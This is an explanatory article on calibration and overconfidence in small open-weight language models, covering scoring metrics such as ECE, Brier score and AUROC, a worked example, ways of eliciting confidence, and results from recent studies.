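# Overconfidence and calibration failures in small open-weight language models

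## Calibration, overconfidence and how they are scored

Small open-weight language models are models of up to about 14 billion parameters that anyone can download and run on a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. When a user asks such a model for its confidence in an answer, it usually outputs a score near the top of the scale, whether the answer is right or wrong. Calibration is how closely these scores match how often the answers are right. A model is overconfident when its scores are higher than its accuracy.

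Shen (2026) reports a typical case in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Shen tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong options echo common misconceptions. On a question about domestic violence law, the model chose a wrong option and stated 90% confidence in it. Small open-weight models often state even higher confidence. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) put 524 trivia questions to seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence for 91.7% of their answers, but their accuracy ranged from 59% to 76%. Six of the seven stated less than 95% confidence for fewer than 13% of their answers, so they must have stated at least 95% for many of their wrong ones.

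People choose small models where they cannot use larger ones. Shen lists private servers with confidential data, devices without a connection, and pipelines that cannot afford to pay for each query. Often no stronger model is available there to check the answer, so the model's stated confidence may be the only warning a user gets. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, count multi-agent systems among the main uses of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that software agents increasingly act on model outputs without supervision. An overconfident mistake in one component then becomes the input of the next. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe the same problem inside a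 single agent, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, check or ask for help, and whose bad decisions affect later steps. Human readers are not much better protected when a model expresses its confidence in words. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 49% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B phrased with strong certainty were wrong.

"Open-weight" means that the developer has published the model's trained parameters, so researchers can read its internal probabilities and activations as well as its text. Many such models come in two versions. The base model is trained only to predict text. The instruction-tuned model, often marked "Instruct" or "it" in the file name, is the base model trained further on example answers and human preferences so that it responds as an assistant. Developers usually publish no calibration information for either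 version. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration score.

### Three properties of a confidence report

Let $c$ be the confidence attached to an answer, between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated when

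$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c) = c,$$

so that of all the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. This is a property of a collection of answers. A single wrong answer at 90% proves nothing, since one in ten such answers ought to be wrong. It is also separate from accuracy: Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which is perfectly calibrated. The value $c$ may come from a number the model writes out, from the probabilities of its words or from repeated sampling, and one model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another.

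Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a model discriminates if its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy on the same $N$ questions:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i).$$

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

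A model can have good calibration but almost no discrimination, meaning that its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Shen's measurements of Google's Gemma3-12B on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge come close to this. The model answered 89.2% correctly, and its confidence lay within about 7 percentage points of its accuracy on average. Yet a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 50.9% of the time (counting ties as half), which is close to chance. Because calibration scores can miss this problem, both *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) report a separate score for discrimination.

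A model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, a model that is right half the time might report 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one. Its average confidence would be 48.5 points above its accuracy, but a threshold of 98.5% would identify every error. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in a group of open models that included Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3 at 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4. Their confidence separated right from wrong answers well but had high calibration error.

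### The scores

Expected calibration error, or ECE, estimates the average distance between confidence and accuracy. Because one answer is only ever right or wrong, the calculation has to pool answers with similar confidence. It sorts them into $M$ bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$, takes the mean confidence and the accuracy in each, and averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

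$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A score of zero means perfect calibration. The reliability diagram uses the same bins to plot accuracy on the vertical axis against mean confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wired for Overconfidence* that the diagram, unlike the single score, shows where on the confidence scale the errors occur and in which direction. The diagram needs the bin counts beside it, because a point based on three answers looks the same as one based on three hundred.

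The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. At 95% confidence, a right answer adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of the total.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence, $c^{+}$, than a randomly chosen wrong answer, $c^{-}$, with ties counted as half:

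$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

Perfect separation gives 1 and no separation gives 0.5. Some definitions omit the second term, but it is necessary for models that repeatedly write the same few round numbers, because a large share of the pairs are ties.

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a standard piece of algebra takes it apart. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the result to Murphy in 1973, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Suppose a model uses only a few confidence values $p_1, \ldots, p_K$. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers with confidence $p_k$, let $q_k$ be the accuracy of those answers, and let $\bar{y}$ be the accuracy overall. The mean squared error among the answers at $p_k$ is

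$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $p_k = q_k$. A model therefore gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Adding up over the confidence values, and splitting the last term into the overall variance of the outcomes minus the part that the grouping explains, gives

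$$\text{BS} = E - R + V.$$

Here $E = \sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$ is the calibration error, $R = \sum_k w_k (\bar{y} - q_k)^2$ is the resolution, and $V = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ is the variance of the outcomes.

Calibration error is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Much of the literature calls this term "reliability", even though a high value is bad. Resolution is large when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. Like AUROC, it reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it ignores direction. If a model's low-confidence answers were right more often than its high-confidence ones, resolution would still be positive, but AUROC would be below 0.5. The formula is exact when all answers in a group share one confidence value, and approximate when the groups are wider bins.

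The last term depends only on how often the model is right. It is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, so a more accurate model starts with a lower Brier score before its confidence is considered. The raw score is therefore a poor way to compare the calibration of a 1-billion-parameter model with that of a 14-billion-parameter one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses as a reference point the score of a model that guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence. That score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the fifteen large commercial models tested did worse.

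### Ten answers worked by hand

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and uses three confidence values.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +0.20 |
| 85% | 4 | 2 | 50% | +0.35 |
| 35% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −0.15 |

Mean confidence is (4 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.35) / 10 = 0.79. Accuracy is 0.60, so the overconfidence gap is 0.19.

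With ten equal bins, each confidence value falls into its own bin, so ECE is the weighted sum 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.25.

To compute the Brier score, we add up the squared errors. Of the four answers at 95%, the three right ones add 0.0025 each and the wrong one adds 0.9025, for a subtotal of 0.91. Of the four at 85%, the two right ones add 0.0225 each and the two wrong ones add 0.7225 each, for 1.49. Of the two at 35%, the right one adds 0.4225 and the wrong one adds 0.1225, for 0.545. The total is 2.945, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.2945. The decomposition gives the same score, since calibration error (0.0695) minus resolution (0.015) plus the variance of the outcomes (0.24) is 0.2945.

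AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 5, and the two are equal in 8. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625.

Now relabel the confidences. Write 75% wherever the model reported 95%, 55% for 85%, and 45% for 35%. The answers stay as they were.

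| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.2945 | 0.2265 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.625 |

ECE has dropped by almost 90%. The Brier score has also improved, entirely because the calibration term fell from 0.0695 to 0.0015, while resolution stayed at 0.015. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* offers a test for useful forecasts, whose resolution should exceed their calibration error. The ten answers pass this test only after the relabelling.

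The relabelling did not change AUROC because it kept the three values in the same order, so every pair of answers is ranked as before. Shen proves more generally that, after any strictly increasing change to the confidences, each cut-off on the new scale keeps exactly the same answers as some cut-off on the old scale. A device that acts only on its most confident answers would still act on the same four and get the same one wrong, but its owner can now read the 75% as an accurate estimate of how often it will be right.

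For small models, it is hard to accept Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's view that AUROC is less useful for deployment than the calibration scores. They consider it less useful because it does not measure whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. Anyone with a few hundred marked answers can relabel a confidence scale, as above, but relabelling cannot rank errors below correct answers if the model did not. Small models are weak at this discrimination. Across the eleven models and two question sets in Shen's study, the highest AUROC was 0.655, not far above that of the invented example.

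### What the bins do to ECE

The value of ECE depends partly on choices unrelated to the model, including how answers are grouped into bins. The most common design uses equal-width bins, which divide the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. The alternative is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) defines both versions as estimators of the same true calibration error.

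The ECE of the ten answers depends on how they are binned. With the original confidences, two equal-width bins split at 50% give 0.25. Two bins of five answers each give 0.19, because the two underconfident answers at 35% share a bin with three overconfident ones at 85%, and the errors partly cancel. The number of bins also matters. After the relabelling, ten equal-width bins give 0.03, while five give 0.01 because the answers at 45% and 55% fall in the same bin.

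Bins that are too wide can hide calibration error. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reported this with the customary 15 bins. Narrow bins can overstate the error when there are few answers. Accuracy in a bin of 20 fluctuates by chance, and because ECE takes absolute values, a bin that comes out too high does not offset one that comes out too low. For example, if a model is perfectly calibrated and every answer has an 80% chance of being right, its expected ECE is about 0.07 with 20 answers per bin and about 0.02 with 200.

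Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulation. They built an artificial model that was perfectly calibrated by design, with confidence scores modelled on those of an image classifier. They then drew samples of 200 answers and computed the binned error with 15 equal-width bins. Over a million repetitions, the error was systematically well above zero. They also found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that equal-mass bins give a more accurate estimate than equal-width ones. Their remedy uses as many equal-mass bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. For seven of ten image classifiers, it led to the same choice of correction method as a more careful estimate of the true error, compared with three of ten for the usual ECE. This evidence comes from image models,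 whose scores spread over a continuous range. Equal-mass bins are awkward for a small language model that writes 95 for most questions, because the boundaries must cut through blocks of identical values.

Published figures for small models come from a mix of these designs. Shen, like Karmakar and Chatterjee, uses ten equal-width bins, and *Know When You're Wrong* uses ten equal-mass bins. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, add an eleventh bin that separates answers at exactly 100% confidence from other high-confidence answers.

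Studies differ in more than how they bin confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) scores the confidence in all four options of each question, three of which are wrong, while most studies score only the option the model chose. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that changing how they normalised the probabilities of the answer letters shifted ECE by 0.149 on average, with the models unchanged. That shift is larger than many of the differences between models that such studies report. ECE values from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same definition, and a difference of a few hundredths on a few hundred questions may be noise.

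Even a well-estimated ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. An ECE of 0.2 can mean that a model's confidence is 20 points too high or 20 points too low, and the two need opposite corrections. Michael and colleagues found both problems in one study. Their eleven models, most of them large, reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Yet on the two easiest question sets, all the models except Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, were underconfident.

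The overconfidence gap shows the direction of miscalibration, which ECE does not, but it cannot replace ECE because overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel to a gap of zero. Shen shows that ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the gap, and that the two are equal when every bin is overconfident. In the ten-answer example, ECE was 0.25 and the gap was 0.19 because the two answers at 35% were underconfident. Karmakar and Chatterjee report both quantities for five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. Gemma-3-4B answered about 16% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.783, so nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

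## Ways to obtain a confidence value from a model

Calculating the scores above requires a confidence value $c$, which in practice can come from any of five kinds of signal. These signals differ in what they measure, what they require and how much compute they use.

| Signal | What it measures | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Probability of the words or letter of the answer | Token probabilities | Almost none |
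| P(True) | Probability of "true" or "yes" when a prompt asks the model whether its answer is right | Token probabilities and a second prompt | One short call |
| Stated percentage | The number the model writes | Text only | A few words, or one short call |
| Hedging words | Phrases such as "probably", or their absence | Text, and a rule that turns phrases into numbers | Little per answer, but the rule needs a survey or marked answers |
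| Answer agreement | Share of repeated samples that give the same answer | Text, and a test for whether two answers match | Several full answers per question |

Many commercial services hide token probabilities, which rules out the first two signals. Anyone running an open-weight model can use all five.

### Token confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, token confidence is the probability of the chosen letter. For a longer answer $a_1, \ldots, a_L$ to a question $x$, the simplest version multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) does:

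$$c = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}).$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35. Many researchers therefore take the $L$-th root of the product, where $L$ is the number of tokens, which brings the value back to 0.9.

Both versions of token confidence measure how likely the wording is, and this is only loosely tied to whether the answer is true. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example of the false sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the last. A right answer can also have low token confidence because the model could have phrased it in many other ways.

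Token confidence also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B) on four question sets. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it when measuring its probability. After the bare question, mean token confidence was 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it was 0.732 and above accuracy in all 20. Confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers better after that prompt, with mean AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757.

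Adding an instruction to give only a short guess to the plain question raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Without the instruction, the model would probably have started a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to even a correct short answer. When the question offered lettered options, the effect on ECE was small for four of the five models. For free-text answers, Kim and Kang recommend measuring token confidence with the same prompt that produced the answer.

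### P(True)

To get P(True), a user first lets the model answer, then shows it the question and the answer in a new prompt and asks whether the answer is right. If the options are A for yes and B for no, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}.$$

In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) tested the method, which they credit to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), on three small models: Ministral-3-3B, Gemma-4-E4B (about 4 billion effective parameters) and Qwen3.5-9B. AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.68 for all three models on MMLU, which has general exam questions, and MedMCQA, which has medical ones. On TruthfulQA, it was 0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.71 for Gemma-4-E4B, but only 0.57 for Ministral-3-3B.

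These values are clearly better than chance, but they may not measure correctness alone. The prompt's criteria are that the answer be "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a correct but unhelpful answer could get a "no". Kapikiran and colleagues call their score "Calibration-AUC", but it is an ordinary AUROC, which measures discrimination rather than calibration.

The results on calibration are mixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared P(True) with length-adjusted token confidence on ARC-Challenge. With one version of the prompt, P(True) lowered ECE from 0.134 to 0.080 for Phi-2 and from 0.383 to 0.320 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, but raised it from 0.119 to 0.275 for Qwen-1.5B and from 0.166 to 0.252 for Qwen-7B. For Qwen-7B, the Brier score improved slightly even though ECE got worse, which is a reason to report both.

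### A stated percentage

The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) argued for this in *Just Ask for Calibration*, when the best-known chatbots did not reveal their token probabilities. Their basic prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Other versions asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, or asked for the confidence in a second turn. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the basic prompt gave an ECE of 0.068 and the four-guess version 0.054, compared with 0.140 for the model's own answer probabilities.

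Tian and colleagues estimated the answer probabilities by sampling ten answers per question, so this result compares stated confidence with answer agreement. It is often cited as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated than token confidence, which the experiment did not quite test. They also tested no small models. The smallest was Llama-2-70B-Chat, where the benefit was already less consistent. Stated confidence cut its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.151 to 0.071, but after rescaling, stated confidence had the worse Brier score (0.186 against 0.156).

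Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested five models on eight question sets. The models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They suggest that the models imitate how people talk about confidence. Vicuna 13B, the only small model among the five, had an average ECE of 0.461 and an average AUROC of 0.525, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors.

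Newer small models are better at stating their confidence, but still not reliable. The five models in Kim and Kang's study stated 91% confidence on average when they were right and 81% when they were wrong. Their stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.702 and a mean ECE of 0.433. Token confidence scored better on both (0.757 and 0.308) when measured in the prompt that produced the answer, but it was worse than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones when measured after the bare question. This choice of prompt may explain some of the disagreement in the literature over which signal is better.

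Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate. On average, the models gave the reference answer 82%, a plausible wrong answer 76%, and the answer to a different question 18%. The reference answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question got the same percentage in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got a higher one in 22%. The stated percentage is therefore much better for detecting answers of the wrong kind, such as a date where the question asks for a name, than for detecting plausible mistakes.

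A user who asks a model for its confidence and has access to token probabilities can use more than the single number the model writes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probability of every possible reply from 0% to 100%. They also vary whether the chat shows the answer as the model's own or the user's, which affects confidence.

### Hedging words and their absence

Users rarely ask for a percentage, and the wording of the answer is usually the only sign of doubt they see. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) used the crudest verbal scale, instructing models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer to questions from Google searches. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B each got about 30% right. Llama marked wrong answers "certain" on 53% of all questions, and Mistral did so on 30%.

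When Ni and colleagues instead labelled answers by token confidence, with a cut-off tuned on a fifth of the questions, the share that was certain and wrong fell to 5% for Llama and 4% for Mistral. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the cut-off marked about nine in ten answers as uncertain. The label matched the outcome for 72.5% of Llama's answers and 71.9% of Mistral's, while marking every answer as uncertain would have matched about 70%. Labels based on the models' own words matched only 45% and 63%.

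Letting a model hedge in its own words offers more levels of confidence, but the phrases must then be converted into numbers. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions, one based on a survey of 123 people about what each phrase means and the other on the measured accuracy of the answers that used each phrase. People differ considerably in how they read these phrases. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence each expression could convey. In English, the two were 23 percentage points apart on average.

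A model could still give each hedge its own consistent meaning, with "perhaps" always marking the same level of doubt. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models do this, including Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling further answers to the same question and taking the share that did not contradict the sentence. Each hedge's value was the average confidence across all sentences containing it, and sentences with no hedge formed a separate group.

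The hedges had similar values, and those values shifted between tasks. Within one task, a hedge's value predicted the confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.10 to 0.16 for the five small models. Across tasks, the error was 0.15 to 0.29. The ranking of the hedges was more stable, but much of that stability came from including sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.79 to 0.47 for Qwen3-4B, but held steady for Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, whether an answer contains a hedge is a more dependable clue to confidence than which hedge it contains.

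### Answer agreement

Answer agreement replaces self-assessment with repetition. A user samples $M$ further answers $\hat{a}_1, \ldots, \hat{a}_M$ to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ, and counts how many match the original answer $a$:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a].$$

If confidence is the share of five samples that match the original answer, it can take only six values, and each sample takes as much compute as the original answer. Option letters are trivial to match, but free text needs a rule for variant spellings or a second model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

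Agreement between sampled answers can be a much better measure of confidence than the model's stated confidence when a wrong answer comes from a slip that the model does not repeat. Xiong and colleagues sampled five answers per question from GPT-3.5. On school maths problems, AUROC rose from 0.548 for stated confidence to 0.927 for agreement, and the average over five question sets rose from 0.564 to 0.730. Adding more samples brought smaller and smaller gains.

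Agreement between repeated answers is a misleading sign of confidence when the model has learned something false and repeats it every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) sampled three extra answers per trivia question from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

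Terranova and colleagues compared four of the five signals, omitting P(True), on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token confidence was the best calibrated, followed by answer agreement, hedging words and stated numbers. Multiple choice favours token confidence because the answer is a single letter, so its wording cannot vary.

### The audit by Karmakar and Chatterjee

Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit is the most detailed comparison of token and stated confidence in small models. It covers 15 open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, ten of them instruction-tuned. The confidence results come from five of the instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

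Each model answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Three are classification tasks: the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2), the topic of a news item (AG News), and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The other two are ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. Every question appeared in five prompt variants: one with a plain instruction, one with the instruction before the question, one with three solved examples, one with a different output format, and one with no explicit instruction. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, the different format was step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

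Karmakar and Chatterjee measured token confidence on MMLU-Pro by having the model produce a single token and reading the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. They measured stated confidence by sending a follow-up message that asked for a decimal between 0 and 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence minus accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
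| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | +78 points | 0.783 | 0.497 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | +71 points | 0.707 | 0.125 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | +67 points | 0.673 | 0.315 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | +61 points | 0.608 | 0.192 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | +60 points | 0.625 | 0.085 |

Random guessing would score 10%, so these models were often close to guessing while stating confidence of roughly 80% to 98%. Token confidence was better calibrated for all five, by widely varying amounts. Llama-3.2-3B's average token confidence almost equalled its accuracy, while Gemma-3-4B's exceeded it by about 53 points. The token column is the least certain part of the table. The paper elsewhere gives the difference between the two ECEs for Mistral-7B as 0.490, but these figures give 0.582. Either way, token confidence has the lower ECE for every model.

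On the four easier benchmarks, token confidence mostly lost this advantage. The ECE of stated confidence minus that of token confidence was typically near zero or negative, and ranged from about −0.32 to +0.30 across combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. In some combinations, stated confidence was therefore much better calibrated than token confidence. This fits a model that states high confidence whatever the task, because high confidence is about right on easy questions.

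### Choices that change the result without changing the model

The audit also shows how easily such figures change. One reason is that researchers publish both raw and normalised token confidence under the same name. Suppose a model's first token is B with probability 0.06, another answer letter with probability 0.02, and a word such as "The" with probability 0.92. The raw confidence in B is 6%. Dividing by the total for all the letters gives 0.06 / 0.08, or 75%.

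The average ECE shift of 0.149 mentioned earlier comes from comparing results with and without normalisation across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. The largest shift was for Mistral-7B on SST-2 with the prompt that changed the output format, where ECE was 0.891 without normalisation and 0.066 with it. Part of the average shift came from an inconsistency in the audit's code, which used one rule to find the letter whose confidence it recorded and another to decide whether the answer was correct. With a single rule for both, the mean shift was 0.114 and the median 0.017. Normalisation therefore makes little difference in most cases and a very large one in a few, especially when the prompt contains solved examples.

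Another weakness of stated confidence is that the reply may not contain a readable number. With the plain instruction, Mistral-7B gave a readable number for 0.2% of SST-2 questions, 0.6% of AG News questions and 42% of MMLU-Pro questions. With the other prompts, excluding the one that changed the output format, at least 80% of its replies were readable in 12 of 15 cases. The audit limited replies to eight tokens, which may have cut off some answers that began with a phrase. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination with fewer than 80% readable replies, because the remaining answers may not be typical. Changing this cut-off to 70% or 90% changed the MMLU-Pro gaps by at most two points.

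Scoring errors can also look like overconfidence. The audit's scorer accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter. It therefore marked correct replies wrong when they reasoned first and ended with a sentence such as "so the answer is C". On ARC-Challenge, the step-by-step prompt appeared to cut accuracy from 71–90% to 10–20%, which is below chance for four options. When Karmakar and Chatterjee had each model finish the same reasoning with a single letter, accuracy returned to 73–90%. Comparing confidence with the original marks would have shown a huge overconfidence gap that did not exist. The MMLU-Pro gaps above are unaffected because they leave out the step-by-step prompt.

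Free-text answers carry the same risk. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that automatic matching had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were correct. In a sample of 100 questions, that is enough to change the calibration result noticeably.

Moving the instruction ahead of the text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on SST-2 and AG News for all five models, but barely affected accuracy on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the prompt. Across the ten instruction-tuned models, the rank correlation between size and sensitivity ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the benchmark, and none was statistically significant.

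### Asking again in different words

A stable measure of confidence should give nearly the same number when a model is asked for it in an equivalent way. Meyer and colleagues tested whether stated percentages do this on 99 TriviaQA questions. They kept each answer fixed and asked two more times for the model's confidence, first as the chance that the answer was correct on a scale from 0 to 100, then as the chance that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. The confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a system using that threshold would have changed whether it accepted them. Some of the change in Claude's confidence may be chance, because the researchers could not switch off random sampling through its interface.

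For small models, the closest evidence comes from the audit's second wording, which asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On MMLU-Pro, the overconfidence gap changed by less than 10 points for four of the five models. For Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 60 to 32 points, but this is weak evidence because only one prompt variant still had enough readable replies. These are changes in averages, so larger changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

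A model's stated confidence can depend as much on the wording of the answer as on the wording of the question. When Kim and Kang replaced one accepted form of a correct TriviaQA answer with the reference form, stated confidence rose by 11 points on average. The increase ranged from 3 points for Llama-3-8B to 23 for Qwen3.5-9B.

Meyer and colleagues also report AUROC values for stated confidence of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. These are far higher than any measured on small models, but neither model is small, so they do not contradict the average of 0.702 for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters or the maximum of 0.655 in Shen's study. The values are also imprecise. DeepSeek's sample contains only nine errors, so moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 0.11.

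## Why confidence reports at the top of the scale hide miscalibration

Small models often state the same confidence for almost every answer. Their stated confidence then gives little indication of which answers are wrong, but they can still get a good calibration score if the questions are easy enough.

### A model that always reports the same number

Suppose a model reports confidence $c$ for every answer and is right with frequency $p$. All its answers fall into one bin, so

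$$\text{ECE} = |c - p|.$$

With only one confidence level, resolution is zero, so the Brier score is the calibration error plus the variance of the outcomes:

$$\text{BS} = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5.

With $c = 0.95$, the scores depend only on how often the model is right:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.03 | 0.0745 | 0.5 |
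| 70% | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.5425 | 0.5 |

The reports are identical in all three rows and carry no information about individual answers. A developer who tested this model only on easy questions could truthfully publish an ECE of 0.03. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* and *CALIBER* warn about the limiting case, in which $c$ equals $p$ and ECE is zero.

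The Brier score does not solve the problem, because it also improves when questions are easier. A second model might be right 60% of the time, reporting 90% confidence for half its answers and 30% for the other half, with both figures accurate. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.81, so its confidence is very useful. But its Brier score is 0.15, about twice as bad as the 0.0745 of the model that always reports 95% and is right 92% of the time.

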